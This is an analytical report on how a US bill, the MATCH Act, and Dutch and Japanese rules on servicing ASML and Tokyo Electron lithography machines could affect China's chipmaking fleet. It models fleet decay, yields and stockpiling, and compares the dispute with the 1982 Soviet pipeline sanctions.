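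The "7-nanometre" in a chip's name is only a label for its generation, and none of its parts need measure 7 nanometres. Such a chip does need lines much closer together than a scanner without EUV can print in one exposure. The factory therefore prints widely spaced lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines. The film on each side remains, so one line becomes two. Repeating the process makes four. SemiAnalysis applies this fourfold method to lines 28 nanometres apart, the tightest wiring on TSMC's 5-nanometre chips. The scanner then only has to print lines 112 nanometres apart, each 56 nanometres wide, which takes a k of 56 × 1.35 ÷ 193 = 0.39. TSMC and SMIC both reached 7 nanometres without EUV by multiplying lines in this way.

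Without EUV, a 7-nanometre process takes extra work on every wafer. It needs about 19 masks for repeated patterning up to the second layer of wiring, while a process with EUV needs about 10, according to a comparison in Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*.

### What wears out, and who replaces it

ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese factories to calibrate machines, replace parts and prevent breakdowns, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Larger jobs are less frequent. An expert quoted in CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) says ASML's machines need maintenance by the company about every six months. There are few public figures on how often particular parts fail.

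| Part | What goes wrong | Usual supplier | Chinese or unofficial substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser | Gas runs out and components wear | Cymer (owned by ASML), Gigaphoton, Coherent | Beijing RSLaser, whose prototype suits 90- and 65-nanometre machines |
| Lenses and other optics | Light and dirt slowly degrade them | Zeiss | Second-hand parts; Chinese optics are not as good |
| Wafer stage | Vibration and positioning errors grow | ASML | Second-hand or unofficial parts |
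| Sensors | Readings drift | ASML and its suppliers | Second-hand or unofficial parts |
| Control and alignment software | Settings no longer match the ageing machine | ASML | Unofficial control parts, without ASML's updates |

The laser is probably the hardest of these to do without, because it is a consumable as well as a precision part. At least one ASML engineer must normally be present when a factory replaces it, even though Gigaphoton, a Japanese company, may have made it. A ban that applied only to ASML could therefore leave Gigaphoton free to supply lasers. RSLaser is the obvious Chinese alternative, but its prototype is generations behind what a 28-nanometre immersion machine needs.

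Independent engineers in China, some of them former lithography specialists, already install and calibrate replacement parts in ASML's machines, so CNAS's claim that only ASML can maintain them is too strong for routine work. The claim is more plausible for software updates and for the specialised repairs for which ASML may send people from the Netherlands.

A scanner also can't work without its coater, which has to match it mechanically and thermally. Tokyo Electron had 89% of the world market for coaters in 2022, and its Chinese competitor Kingsemi has reached only the 28-nanometre generation. If Japan halted coater servicing, even a well-maintained Dutch scanner could sit idle. Without imports, resist would run out even sooner. Chinese suppliers have under 1% of the market for immersion resist, and a factory can't stockpile several years' supply because the resist deteriorates in storage.

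### Why advanced chips suffer first

Each layer of a chip has to line up with the layers below it. ASML's best immersion machines keep the alignment error, called overlay, within about 2.5 nanometres. The error grows as stages wear and sensors drift, and repeated patterning gives it more chances to ruin the chip.

A simple model shows how uneven the damage is. Suppose an advanced chip fails if any of ten critical exposures is more than 3 nanometres out of place, while an older chip tolerates 8 nanometres. A healthy machine keeps 99.7% of its errors within 2.5 nanometres, and a neglected one only within 5. If the errors follow a normal distribution and are independent of each other, the shares of chips that survive are:

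| | Healthy machine | Neglected machine |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chip | 99.7% | 47% |
| Older chip | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The factory has lost half its advanced chips, though the machine hasn't broken down and an outsider counting machines would notice nothing. A yield of 20%, the figure CSIS's sources gave for Huawei's processors, would fall to under 10%.

Real factories can limit the loss. They measure the alignment before etching, and if it is poor, they can strip off the resist and expose the wafer again. That saves the wafer but takes more scanner time. They can also swap the neglected machine for a better one from a 28-nanometre line.

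### The Chinese fleet

Chinese factories are thought to be running more than 300 DUV machines, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). According to TechPowerUp, ASML's China president said in late 2023 that about 1,400 of the company's machines were in the country. That total included measuring machines and presumably dry DUV scanners, which print coarser patterns without water, so the 300 probably refers to immersion machines.

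Many of ASML's machines in China are new. IO+ puts Chinese purchases between 2024 and early 2026 at more than $13 billion. TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade* gives a price of close to $90 million for an immersion machine. At that price, $13 billion would buy about 144 machines, or nearly half the fleet. New machines should need fewer major repairs in their first years without support, so these purchases may have extended how long Chinese chipmakers can manage without it, as well as adding capacity.

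The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained ASML's sales data for its 2025 investigation and worked out China's share of the machines sold.

| Share of ASML's unit sales that went to China | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry lithography | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

The committee also found that Chinese orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, two of ASML's best immersion models, fell to zero once the Dutch government restricted them in late 2023. Orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. Officially, most of these went to factories making older chips, but the 1980i can also make 7-nanometre chips, with more waste. In 2024 ASML sold $2.98 billion worth of products to Chinese companies that were already on an American restriction list. Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion worth, and the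 three American toolmakers together sold them $786 million worth.

The fleet is still growing, though probably more slowly. ASML expects China to account for about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from 33% in 2025. John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, wrote in April that the company planned to begin further DUV shipments to China as early as autumn, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026).

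### What ASML and Tokyo Electron may still service

The Dutch export rules first covered new machines and were later extended to parts and software. In late 2023 the Dutch government began requiring licences for the NXT:2000i and more advanced models. The United States controlled the less advanced 1970i and 1980i, but only for certain advanced factories. On 7 September 2024 the Dutch government took over licensing for those two models. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) called this a technical change with no expected effect on the company's results that year.

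A few days later, Sterling of Reuters reported a clarification that ASML also needed a Dutch licence to supply spare parts and software updates for restricted machines it had already sold to Chinese customers. So the Netherlands can cut off much of the support for these models by refusing licences, without a new law.

The Dutch government has been reluctant to use that power fully. By April 2024 the Biden administration was urging it to stop ASML from servicing machines sold before the Dutch controls, according to Fortune (2024). That August, Bloomberg reported that the government would let ASML's licences to service and supply parts for its best immersion machines expire at the end of the year (van Gerven, 2024, *ASML faces more restrictions in China*). But in April 2026, *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (van Gerven, 2026) reported that the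 Dutch still allowed servicing, unlike the Americans. The government must have granted new permissions, or the planned restriction was narrower than Bloomberg's report suggested.

| ASML's work in China | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Selling the NXT:2000i and later models | Needs a Dutch licence; sales of the best models have stopped |
| Selling the NXT:1970i and 1980i | Dutch licensing; most Chinese factories can still buy them |
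| Basic maintenance | Allowed |
| Parts and software updates for restricted models | Needs a Dutch licence |
| Controlled American parts for restricted systems | Not available without American permission |
| Upgrades that clearly improve performance | Restricted |

Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said in 2024 that under US rules the company could service the restricted systems, but not with American content, and could install and service everything else, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*. ASML had also asked BIS for permission to send items from the United States to its Chinese repair subsidiaries and to SwaySure and SiEn, two chipmakers linked to Huawei. BIS had approved none of the applications that the House committee saw. ASML runs a repair centre in Beijing, which it was reportedly upgrading in 2025, so it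 can do a lot of work without shipping machines or large assemblies abroad.

Japan also allows most servicing. According to ChinaTalk, Tokyo Electron can still maintain deposition and etching machines in factories known to make advanced chips, even types of machines it can no longer sell there.

The House committee suggested that BIS could restrict foreign engineers without waiting for allies or Congress by issuing guidance that advanced Chinese factories have probably acquired equipment in breach of the controls. Servicing that equipment would then require a licence under General Prohibition 10. CNAS also thinks the legal basis is clear, but it looks weaker here than for Huawei's Ascend processors, because many lithography machines reached China legally before any control applied to them and the prohibition doesn't cover those. BIS would have to show why a violation was likely for each machine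 or part, or else rely on engineers being too cautious to test the presumption.

### How long would the machines last?

CNAS predicts that cutting off servicing would "significantly degrade" China's immersion fleet within a year. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect all the machines to stop working by then. In 2024, Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* suggested that advanced machines might stop working in 2025. Kotasthane (2026), in *ASML's Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal*, calls the fleet a "depreciating asset" without servicing, but doesn't estimate how fast it would degrade.

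The evidence for the one-year figure is thin. CNAS bases its argument on the unnamed expert's six-month service interval, which doesn't show how long a machine can run without servicing. A machine that misses two services may keep running but print less accurately or stop more often. CNAS also says that regular servicing can extend a machine's life to 30 years, and ASML promises in *Refurbished systems* to support the PAS 5500, a family that dates from the early 1990s, "through 2035 and beyond". But both examples involve machines with ASML's support, so they don't show how quickly a machine declines without it.

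ChinaTalk notes that ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers locally and that subcontractors do some of the work. Sceptics argue that if the companies left, these engineers could keep repairing the same machines for a Chinese employer at higher pay. That is a good reason to doubt that production would suddenly stop. The engineers Jinhua lost had been sent from Taiwan by UMC and could go home, whereas ASML's Chinese staff already live in China. But they would still lose ASML's software updates, its new parts and the colleagues in the Netherlands they call about unfamiliar faults.

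The *Financial Times* also reported that Chinese factories, including SMIC's, had unofficially improved older immersion machines with stages, optics, sensors and control systems bought on secondary markets, some of them from machines dismantled outside China. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* says this work went beyond what ASML was allowed to do. Factories that can improve a machine's alignment should also be able to do many ordinary repairs. But ASML was still providing basic maintenance at the time, and nobody has published how many machines the factories worked on or how many attempts failed.

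According to Asia Times, a Chinese company took an ASML machine apart to study it, couldn't put it back together and had to ask ASML for help. The story comes from a single commentator's post, so it deserves little weight.

Skilled people may be scarcer than parts. CNAS argues that China has a limited number of senior lithography engineers, and that a cut-off would force it to choose between keeping old machines running and developing new ones.

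Neither side has failure data from a fleet that lost all of ASML's support. While local engineers and stored parts are available, the fleet as a whole seems more likely to lose 5% to 15% a year than 50%. The one-year forecast is much more plausible for accuracy on the hardest layers of a 7-nanometre chip, where a drift of a few nanometres is too much.

### A fleet of 100 machines

If a group of factories starts with 100 machines, buys no more, and loses a fraction d of those remaining each year, it will have 100 × (1 − d)³ machines after three years.

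| Yearly loss | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 12 |
| 15% | 85 | 72 | 61 |
| 5% | 95 | 90 | 86 |

Stored parts delay the decline. If they prevent all losses in the first year and the fleet then loses 15% a year, 72 of the original 100 machines are still running at the end of the third year.

The owner can also strip some broken machines to repair the others. If each stripped machine supplies enough parts to repair n more, the owner loses only one machine in every n + 1 failures, and the yearly loss falls from d to d ÷ (n + 1).

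| Yearly failures | Left after 3 years, no stripping | One repair per stripped machine | Four repairs per stripped machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 42 | 73 |
| 15% | 61 | 79 | 91 |
| 5% | 86 | 93 | 97 |

For example, if 15 of 100 machines break down in the first year and each stripped machine supplies parts for four repairs, the owner can strip 3 of the broken machines and return the other 12 to work. This depends on different parts failing in different machines. If nearly every breakdown is caused by a worn-out laser, the stripped machines have no working lasers to reuse, and the method achieves almost nothing. Used parts also have less life left in them, and someone still has to calibrate each repaired machine.

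The number of surviving machines is a poor guide to how many AI chips China can make. ASML's flagship immersion machine can expose up to 330 wafers an hour. If a machine in China averages half that rate around the clock, it makes about 120,000 exposures a month. CSIS's sources put SMIC's 7-nanometre output at 20,000 wafers a month. At 19 exposures per wafer, that output requires 380,000 exposures a month, which would occupy just over three machines. Other layers need exposures too, but even three times as many exposures would occupy only about ten machines.

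SMIC has probably expanded since then, and a factory needs some machines in reserve. Still, if China's fleet of 300 machines halved every year, 37 would be left after three years, several times what SMIC's reported output required. China could reserve its best machines for making Huawei's processors and let other production shrink. But those few machines would have to stay accurate, and moving a scanner to another factory means setting it up and calibrating it again, which ASML's engineers normally do.

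Memory makers would compete for the same machines. Tom's Hardware expects CXMT to reach about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and CXMT makes its more advanced memory with repeated immersion exposures because it has no EUV. If each wafer took ten exposures, an illustrative figure, CXMT would need 29 machines. In the most pessimistic case, those 29 and SMIC's ten would use up the entire surviving fleet.

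### Can Chinese machines fill the gap?

China began producing its own immersion machines in 2026. Potkin (2026) identified the maker as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that took in teams from two earlier lithography developers, SMEE and Yuliangsheng. It reportedly plans to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. By the end of July it had delivered the first five, which entered testing in chip factories, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). By comparison, ASML shipped 131 immersion systems in 2025, Euronext reported.

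The Chinese machine's quality is uncertain. The *Financial Times* compared an earlier Yuliangsheng prototype, which SMIC has tested since September 2025, with a model ASML launched in 2008. The new machine reportedly prints 28-nanometre-class patterns in one exposure and could reach 7 nanometres with repeated patterning, but no speed or alignment figures are public. Such announcements warrant caution. In 2023 SMEE said it had a 28-nanometre immersion machine, but the machine never went into use, and state media deleted a report of its success.

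Forecasts of when China will produce its own immersion lithography machines at commercial scale differ by several years. In 2026 UBS, a Swiss bank, expected volume production to begin between 2028 and 2031. Its analysts judged from patents that Chinese lithography had reached roughly the stage ASML had in 2004. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* used ASML's history as a guide and predicted commercial-scale machines in the mid-2030s. Tom's Hardware reports that forecast's range as 2032 to 2038, with a middle value of 2035, for a commercially viable machine that can make 7-nanometre chips.

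Both forecasts could be right, because they partly concern different things. By 2030, China might be producing dozens of machines a year for 28-nanometre chips and still lack one accurate enough to make 7-nanometre chips economically. Patents are also weak evidence of reliability, because toolmakers learn to make machines reliable mostly from years of breakdowns in customers' factories.

How much the difference matters depends on the rate of decay. Suppose a complete cut-off begins at the start of 2027 with 300 machines in China. In the optimistic case, Chinese companies add 20 machines that year, 40 in 2028 and 60 in 2029. Only the figure of 20 is a reported plan.

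| Yearly loss of ASML machines | Fleet after 3 years, no Chinese machines | With 20, 40 and 60 added |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37 | 122 |
| 15% | 184 | 293 |
| 5% | 257 | 373 |

The table applies the same loss rate to the Chinese machines. If 15% of machines are lost each year, the new machines would almost keep the fleet's size steady. If each new machine did only half the work of an ASML machine, the fleet would do the work of about 238 ASML machines. If 50% are lost each year, even this rapid growth couldn't prevent a severe shortage. If the AI Futures Project is right and useful 7-nanometre machines arrive only in 2035, a fleet losing 15% a year would have shrunk to about 82 machines by then.

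Aishengna's plans also depend on foreign suppliers. Many critical components come from Japan, and late deliveries have limited production in 2026 to about five machines. Under a ban on servicing ASML's scanners, Aishengna could still buy these components unless Japan also restricted them. The House committee recommended controls on such parts for this reason. The controls would probably slow Chinese replacements at a lower cost than a servicing ban, because they would end sales of components rather than the maintenance of 300 machines. Any machines Aishengna makes will have customers, because since the end of 2025 Chinese chipmakers have had to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers.

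### Damage to older chips

Chinese factories use immersion machines to make not only AI processors but also 28-nanometre and similar chips for cars, appliances and industrial equipment. A countrywide end to servicing would reduce the supply of these chips too, including to foreign manufacturers. The House committee would accept that, because it regards China's growing share of older chips as a threat in itself and notes that military systems also use them.

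A government more interested in AI could forbid servicing only at advanced factories. But stages and sensors could still reach those factories through less restricted ones, as SMIC's spare parts did. A countrywide ban would close that route, but it would first hurt older factories, which are not the government's main target. Because 7-nanometre chips need few machines and have political priority, China would protect their production by taking good scanners and parts from older factories, so car chips could run short well before Huawei's processors.

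As a possible compromise, ASML could keep servicing machines at older factories if the owner accepted regular inspections, returned each worn part before receiving a new one, and let ASML track each machine's location. The House committee proposed inspections and tracking for machines that remain legal to sell. Requiring returns would prevent factories from stockpiling parts, and a machine moved to an advanced production line would lose support. ASML's staff can make these checks only while they are still allowed into the factories.

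## The MATCH Act and its demand that allies stop servicing Chinese factories

The Netherlands can already stop much of ASML's servicing in China by refusing licences, and Japan could write a similar rule for Tokyo Electron. Both have mostly let the work continue. The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) would set them a deadline, after which the United States would apply its own controls to their companies. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released a defence bill that includes a version of the act. As of 9 December neither chamber had passed that text.

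### From the April bill to the December text

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) on 2 April with co-sponsors from both parties. Senators Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim introduced a Senate version the same month. The House bill lists 15 Chinese companies as deserving comprehensive controls: SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong and ten toolmakers. It would have given US officials 150 days to persuade every allied country that makes critical chipmaking equipment to restrict that equipment. If any country refused, the United States would have had to extend its own controls to that country's exports and deny licences for all servicing at the covered factories.

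The House Foreign Affairs Committee's substitute text of 22 April (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would make it harder for officials to leave equipment off the list. They would have to explain their method and certify that the government had no information that an omitted item belonged on it.

In June, Baumgartner offered a milder version as an amendment to the House's defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

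| | April bill | June amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Review of equipment and factories | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
| Account to Congress of talks with allies | Within 90 days | Within 120 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time waiver | Up to 90 more days | Up to 60 more days |
| Sales of critical equipment | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at covered factories | Licence required, under a policy of denial | Licence required |
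| Huawei and Hua Hong | Covered by name | Covered only where a factory makes advanced chips |
| Existing foreign-owned factories | Exempt | Exempt |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

The change to servicing matters most for a stockpile. The April bill would have made ASML stop maintaining machines at the covered factories. The June amendment would let BIS license routine maintenance and refuse only upgrades, which is close to what the Dutch government does now. But the amendment is ambiguous, because it also requires an annual certificate that servicing applications "are reviewed under the same standard", directly after a clause that sets a presumption of denial for exports. A strict administration could read that as a near-ban on servicing, while one that wanted a trade deal with China could approve nearly everything.

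In July the House passed its own defence bill by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The same month, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's version would include the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act on chip sales and the Chip Security Act on location checks. Senator Tim Scott, the Banking Committee chairman and the last lawmaker whose approval the three measures needed, agreed on 3 December to attach them, according to Faisal.

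On the morning of 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the measure might still be delayed until 2027. Later that day, the measure appeared in the negotiated text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

McGuire, who testified on chipmaking tools in 2025, told Reuters that negotiators had softened the act, but that it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can buy today (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The text also presses allies to stop maintaining tools at Chinese chip factories, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised in Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till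 Kina* (2026). The House Rules Committee was due to take up the defence bill containing the act on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act has a good chance of becoming law, but its final deadlines and exemptions may differ from those of June.

### Which machines and factories the act would cover

Both the April and June versions use two overlapping lists. The first covers "chokepoint" equipment, meaning tools and components that China does not make in high volume at comparable quality. Controls on this equipment apply countrywide, to servicing as well as sales. The second list covers factories, where the controls extend to almost any item with a link to American technology. In the June amendment, the factory list includes every Chinese toolmaker and every Chinese-owned site that makes advanced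 chips. It also includes every site belonging to SMIC, CXMT or YMTC, if US controls already restricted that company on 1 January 2026.

Suppose a small Chinese foundry makes only 28-nanometre chips. ASML would need a licence to repair the foundry's immersion scanner, but Tokyo Electron could repair an ordinary cleaning machine there without one. Both companies would need licences for repairs at SMIC, even at its older factories. That would close one of SMIC's main routes for spare parts, from its less restricted factories to its advanced one in Shanghai. Parts could still leak from other companies' factories.

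The MATCH Act's controls cover toolmakers, which could slow China's efforts to replace ASML. Shanghai Aishengna, which makes China's first immersion machines, depends on components from Japan. If Japan adopted the controls, or the United States imposed them, those deliveries would need licences under a presumption of denial or would stop.

The June amendment is weaker on memory. The April bill automatically covered the tools that make vertical connections through a memory stack, which CXMT needs for HBM, and cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep, narrow holes through the many layers of flash memory. The June text mentions neither. Officials could still add them, and the US control list may already include some. But China was shorter of HBM than of processor dies in 2026, so leaving these tools out could matter more to its AI industry than the extra 90 days.

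The exemption for existing foreign-owned factories would protect plants that Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC run in China. It would end if a Chinese company bought one of them.

### How American law would reach ASML and Tokyo Electron

BIS usually has no jurisdiction over a foreign-made machine sold to China if controlled American parts make up 25% or less of its value. The MATCH Act would let it claim jurisdiction over a machine with any such parts, or one containing a chip presumed to have been designed or made with American technology.

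The December 2024 rule already covers such machines, except those from Japan, the Netherlands and other exempt countries. The June amendment suggests that BIS could remove the exemption. BIS would then also have to write to the chief executives of allied toolmakers to describe the new controls and the penalties for breaking them.

Another method would be to put conditions on the supply of American components. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes lasers in San Diego, so they are American goods. BIS could let Cymer keep supplying ASML on condition that none of the lasers goes into a machine for China or replaces a worn-out laser there. This condition would be easier to defend in law than a claim of jurisdiction over a whole Dutch machine, and ASML could not easily ignore it. Japan's Gigaphoton makes competing lasers, so the condition would be less effective without Japanese cooperation.

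The amendment also mentions General Prohibition 10, but that would help only against machines that reached China illegally.

The American claim to jurisdiction goes furthest on servicing. If Japan refused to act, a Japanese engineer repairing a Japanese machine in Wuhan with a Japanese part could need permission from Washington. Both versions of the bill define servicing to include installation, training, remote diagnosis, software updates and even advice on maintenance. The same rule would cover Chinese engineers who left ASML to work directly for SMIC, but they would have much less to fear from American penalties.

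ASML and Tokyo Electron would probably comply, because they need American parts and customers. But Washington can't easily carry out its most severe threats. American chip factories depend on ASML's EUV machines, so if BIS cut ASML off from American technology altogether, it would damage the industry it was trying to protect. A narrow ban on particular components or services is a more credible threat.

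If an ally adopted matching controls, Washington could lift its own controls on that country's exports. This gives allies a reason to act first, since they would then issue the licences themselves. Washington would have to restore its controls within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its rules.

### Does the deadline invite buying ahead?

The act's drafters expected stockpiling. To use the waiver, the Secretary of Commerce must report "concrete and verifiable" steps to prevent it. But this condition applies only to the extension, and the June amendment doesn't require any limit on purchases during the first 240 days.

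If the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026 and the June deadlines still applied, allies would have until 17 August 2027, or 16 October with the waiver. Because the April bill was public, Chinese buyers would have had more than 16 months' notice by August, compared with four to six months before the 2024 controls on memory.

ASML's output sets a rough upper limit on how many machines China could buy in the rush. ASML shipped 131 immersion systems in 2025, and China's share of shipments peaked at 70% in 2024. The table assumes that output and share, and a Chinese fleet of 300 machines that loses 15% a year once servicing ends.

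| Deadline | Immersion machines ASML makes in that time | Sold to China at 70% | Months from signing until the fleet is back to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 days | 54 | 38 | 14 |
| 240 days | 86 | 60 | 21 |
| 300 days | 108 | 75 | 26 |

With a 240-day deadline, the fleet would grow to about 360 machines and take 21 months from signing to return to its starting size. If China's share of ASML's sales stayed at its 2026 level of 20%, the fleet would gain only 17 machines and return to its starting size in about 12 months. The shorter period seems more likely, because China's share of ASML's sales fell in 2026 despite the warning, and strong demand from other chipmakers leaves ASML fewer machines to divert.

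A servicing ban also reduces the benefit of buying equipment before the deadline. Installation counts as servicing, so ASML would need a licence to set up a scanner that was still in its crate when the deadline passed. A scanner installed in time would need repairs before long. The ban would not limit the use of stockpiled high-bandwidth memory in this way, because the memory needs no support from Samsung once a buyer has it.

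Spare parts are a bigger problem because they take up little space, prolong the life of machines already in use, and can be ordered without waiting for ASML to build anything. A year's extra supply of the parts that fail most often could postpone most of the ban's effect by about a year. A cap on parts deliveries would prevent this if it started on the day the bill became law. The Dutch government could impose one immediately through its existing licences, but would do so only if it wanted the policy to succeed.

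A much shorter deadline would reduce stockpiling but leave almost no time for an agreement. After the American controls of October 2022, Japan's new rules took 289 days to come into force and the Dutch rules took 329. Although both governments had agreed to act, the Dutch would have missed even the extended deadline.

### What the toolmakers could lose

China provided between 36% and 44% of each large toolmaker's sales in 2024, according to the companies' annual reports. Servicing is also a big business, although the companies define it differently. Lam's servicing figure, for instance, includes refurbished machines and new ones for older factories.

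| Company | China's share of sales, 2024 financial year | Servicing, parts and upgrades as a share of all sales |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | 36% | 23% |
| Tokyo Electron | 44% | About a quarter |
| Applied Materials | 37% | 23% |
| Lam Research | 42% | 40% |
| KLA | 43% | 24% |

China's share has fallen since then. By 2025 it was about a third or slightly less at ASML and the three American companies.

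Estimates of ASML's exposure are fairly close. IO+ says up to $9 billion of sales are at risk. Morningstar, an investment research firm, put the figure at €5 billion to €7 billion, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). ASML's total sales in 2025 were €32.7 billion, so a 20% share for China would be €6.5 billion. Both estimates therefore amount to losing most or all of ASML's Chinese business. The real loss could be smaller, because ASML could still sell some less advanced machines to unlisted factories and serve foreign-owned ones.

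Morningstar added that ASML could sell most of the affected machines to other customers. It could not redirect its servicing work the same way, because the machines would remain in China. ASML earned about €8.2 billion from servicing and upgrades in 2025. If a fifth of that came from China, a complete servicing ban would cost it about €1.6 billion a year. ASML could send some of its engineers elsewhere, but it would lose the contracts. *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) also treats servicing as a separate business.

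American toolmakers have already lost such work. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, complains that these companies face tougher rules than their Dutch and Japanese competitors. The House committee's sales data support the complaint, showing that in 2024 ASML and Tokyo Electron together sold more than five times as much to restricted Chinese companies as the three American toolmakers.

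The act would take away from competitors the same business that American companies have lost, though the American companies would not get their contracts back. This would at least stop Tokyo Electron from using its service teams to win orders that once went to Lam or Applied. The American companies could also lose some of their remaining sales, because the act would put all American chokepoint equipment under countrywide controls. KLA looks the most exposed, since China makes few wafer inspection machines. Chinese etching machines are much better established, so some of Lam's products might not qualify as chokepoints.

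A clause in the June amendment protects American companies from unequal treatment by specifying that nothing in the act directs officials to adopt controls that allies do not match in practice. An administration reluctant to confront allies might use the clause as an excuse to leave American rules unchanged too.

### Objections from allies, ASML and China

The Dutch government has opposed the bill from the start, arguing that each country should decide its own export controls. Dutch members of parliament backed that position in November, and some called for Europe-wide protective measures, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese report based on DIGITIMES. Rob Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, called the act "extremely ill-advised and, furthermore, unnecessary" in early December, given the rules already in place. He had promised to raise it with President Trump at the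 G20 summit in Miami. His trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, flew to Washington on 9 December to lobby against it.

Jetten's claim that existing rules are enough is hard to accept if the aim is to reduce the number of working machines, because those rules still allow basic maintenance and sales of the 1980i. His objection to American control over Dutch exports is much stronger, and would apply even if the policy worked.

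Japan faces the same choice. Tokyo Electron depended on China for a larger share of its 2024 sales than ASML did, and Japanese manufacturers need Chinese rare earths. But Japan's cooperation matters as much as the Netherlands', because if the United States reached an agreement only with the Dutch, China would still have a steady supply of Japanese coaters, resist and lasers.

ASML says the act would backfire by speeding up China's own toolmaking. That argument is stronger for etching, where YMTC turned to Chinese machines after Lam left, than for lithography, where factories have few domestic machines to switch to. The act's definition of a chokepoint would also exclude tools that China already makes well.

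In July, Beijing denounced the three American chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It could respond by withholding rare earths or ordering companies in China not to comply. An order like the one in the oil-refinery case would bind the Chinese subsidiaries of ASML and Tokyo Electron, including ASML's repair centre in Beijing.

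In the United States, defence hawks and right-wing critics of corporations support the act. Representatives of three conservative groups, American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation, urged House leaders to keep strong chip controls in the final defence bill. The measures also gained momentum after revelations about Nvidia's ties to the Singapore company Megaspeed. That scandal concerned smuggled processors, so it is a weak argument for restricting repairs to lithography machines.

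### The Soviet pipeline dispute of 1982

The United States has tried to compel its allies before. In the early 1980s, Western European companies were supplying equipment for a pipeline to bring Soviet gas to Europe. After Poland declared martial law in December 1981, the Reagan administration stopped American companies from supplying the project. On 18 June 1982 it extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European companies that made equipment under American licences, such as gas turbines based on General Electric's designs.

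European governments refused to cooperate. France ordered the local subsidiary of Dresser, an American company, to deliver its compressors, and Britain used a recent law to forbid several companies from complying with the American ban. The United States responded by denying American goods and technology to companies that broke the ban. In September a court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of another American company, to deliver equipment for the Soviet Union, ruling that the ban did not excuse a failure to deliver. Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November, after 148 days. The pipeline began delivering gas to Western Europe in 1984.

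The dispute shows that allied governments can defeat American controls if they order their companies to deliver. The Netherlands could try ordering ASML to keep servicing Chinese factories. A Chinese customer could also cite the Sensor case in a Dutch court, unless its service contract excuses ASML from work that breaks export rules.

But the American position is stronger now. A turbine maker that already had General Electric's drawings could make more rotors without further help, whereas ASML continually needs American lasers and other parts for its machines worldwide. Even if the Netherlands ordered ASML to service scanners in China, it could not make Cymer ship the lasers from the United States.

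Companies may also comply against their own governments' wishes. When the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the European Union told European companies not to obey them. Many large ones, including Total and Maersk, left Iran anyway because they valued access to the American market and banks more than their Iranian business. ASML is in a similar position with China, though China is a far more valuable customer than Iran was.

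It is therefore easier to compel a company than its government, but the act depends on the cooperation of both. Dutch officials would still decide whether to share intelligence, inspect shipments and investigate middlemen who sell used parts. If they saw the policy as an attack on Dutch sovereignty, they could comply with the American rules as written and still do nothing to stop evasion.

European leaders in 1982 also complained that the United States was selling grain to the Soviet Union while asking them to give up their own contracts. The Dutch can make the same complaint today, because Washington licenses Nvidia to sell H200s to China while asking ASML to stop repairing machines there.

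### Negotiation, compensation and letters to suppliers

The United States could keep negotiating without the threat. That worked for equipment sales in 2023, but the Dutch still allow basic maintenance more than two years after Washington pressed them to end it. A deadline may be the only way to change this, but it could work better if the United States demanded less. The Dutch might accept limits on parts and upgrades at SMIC's advanced factories more readily than a ban covering every immersion scanner in China.

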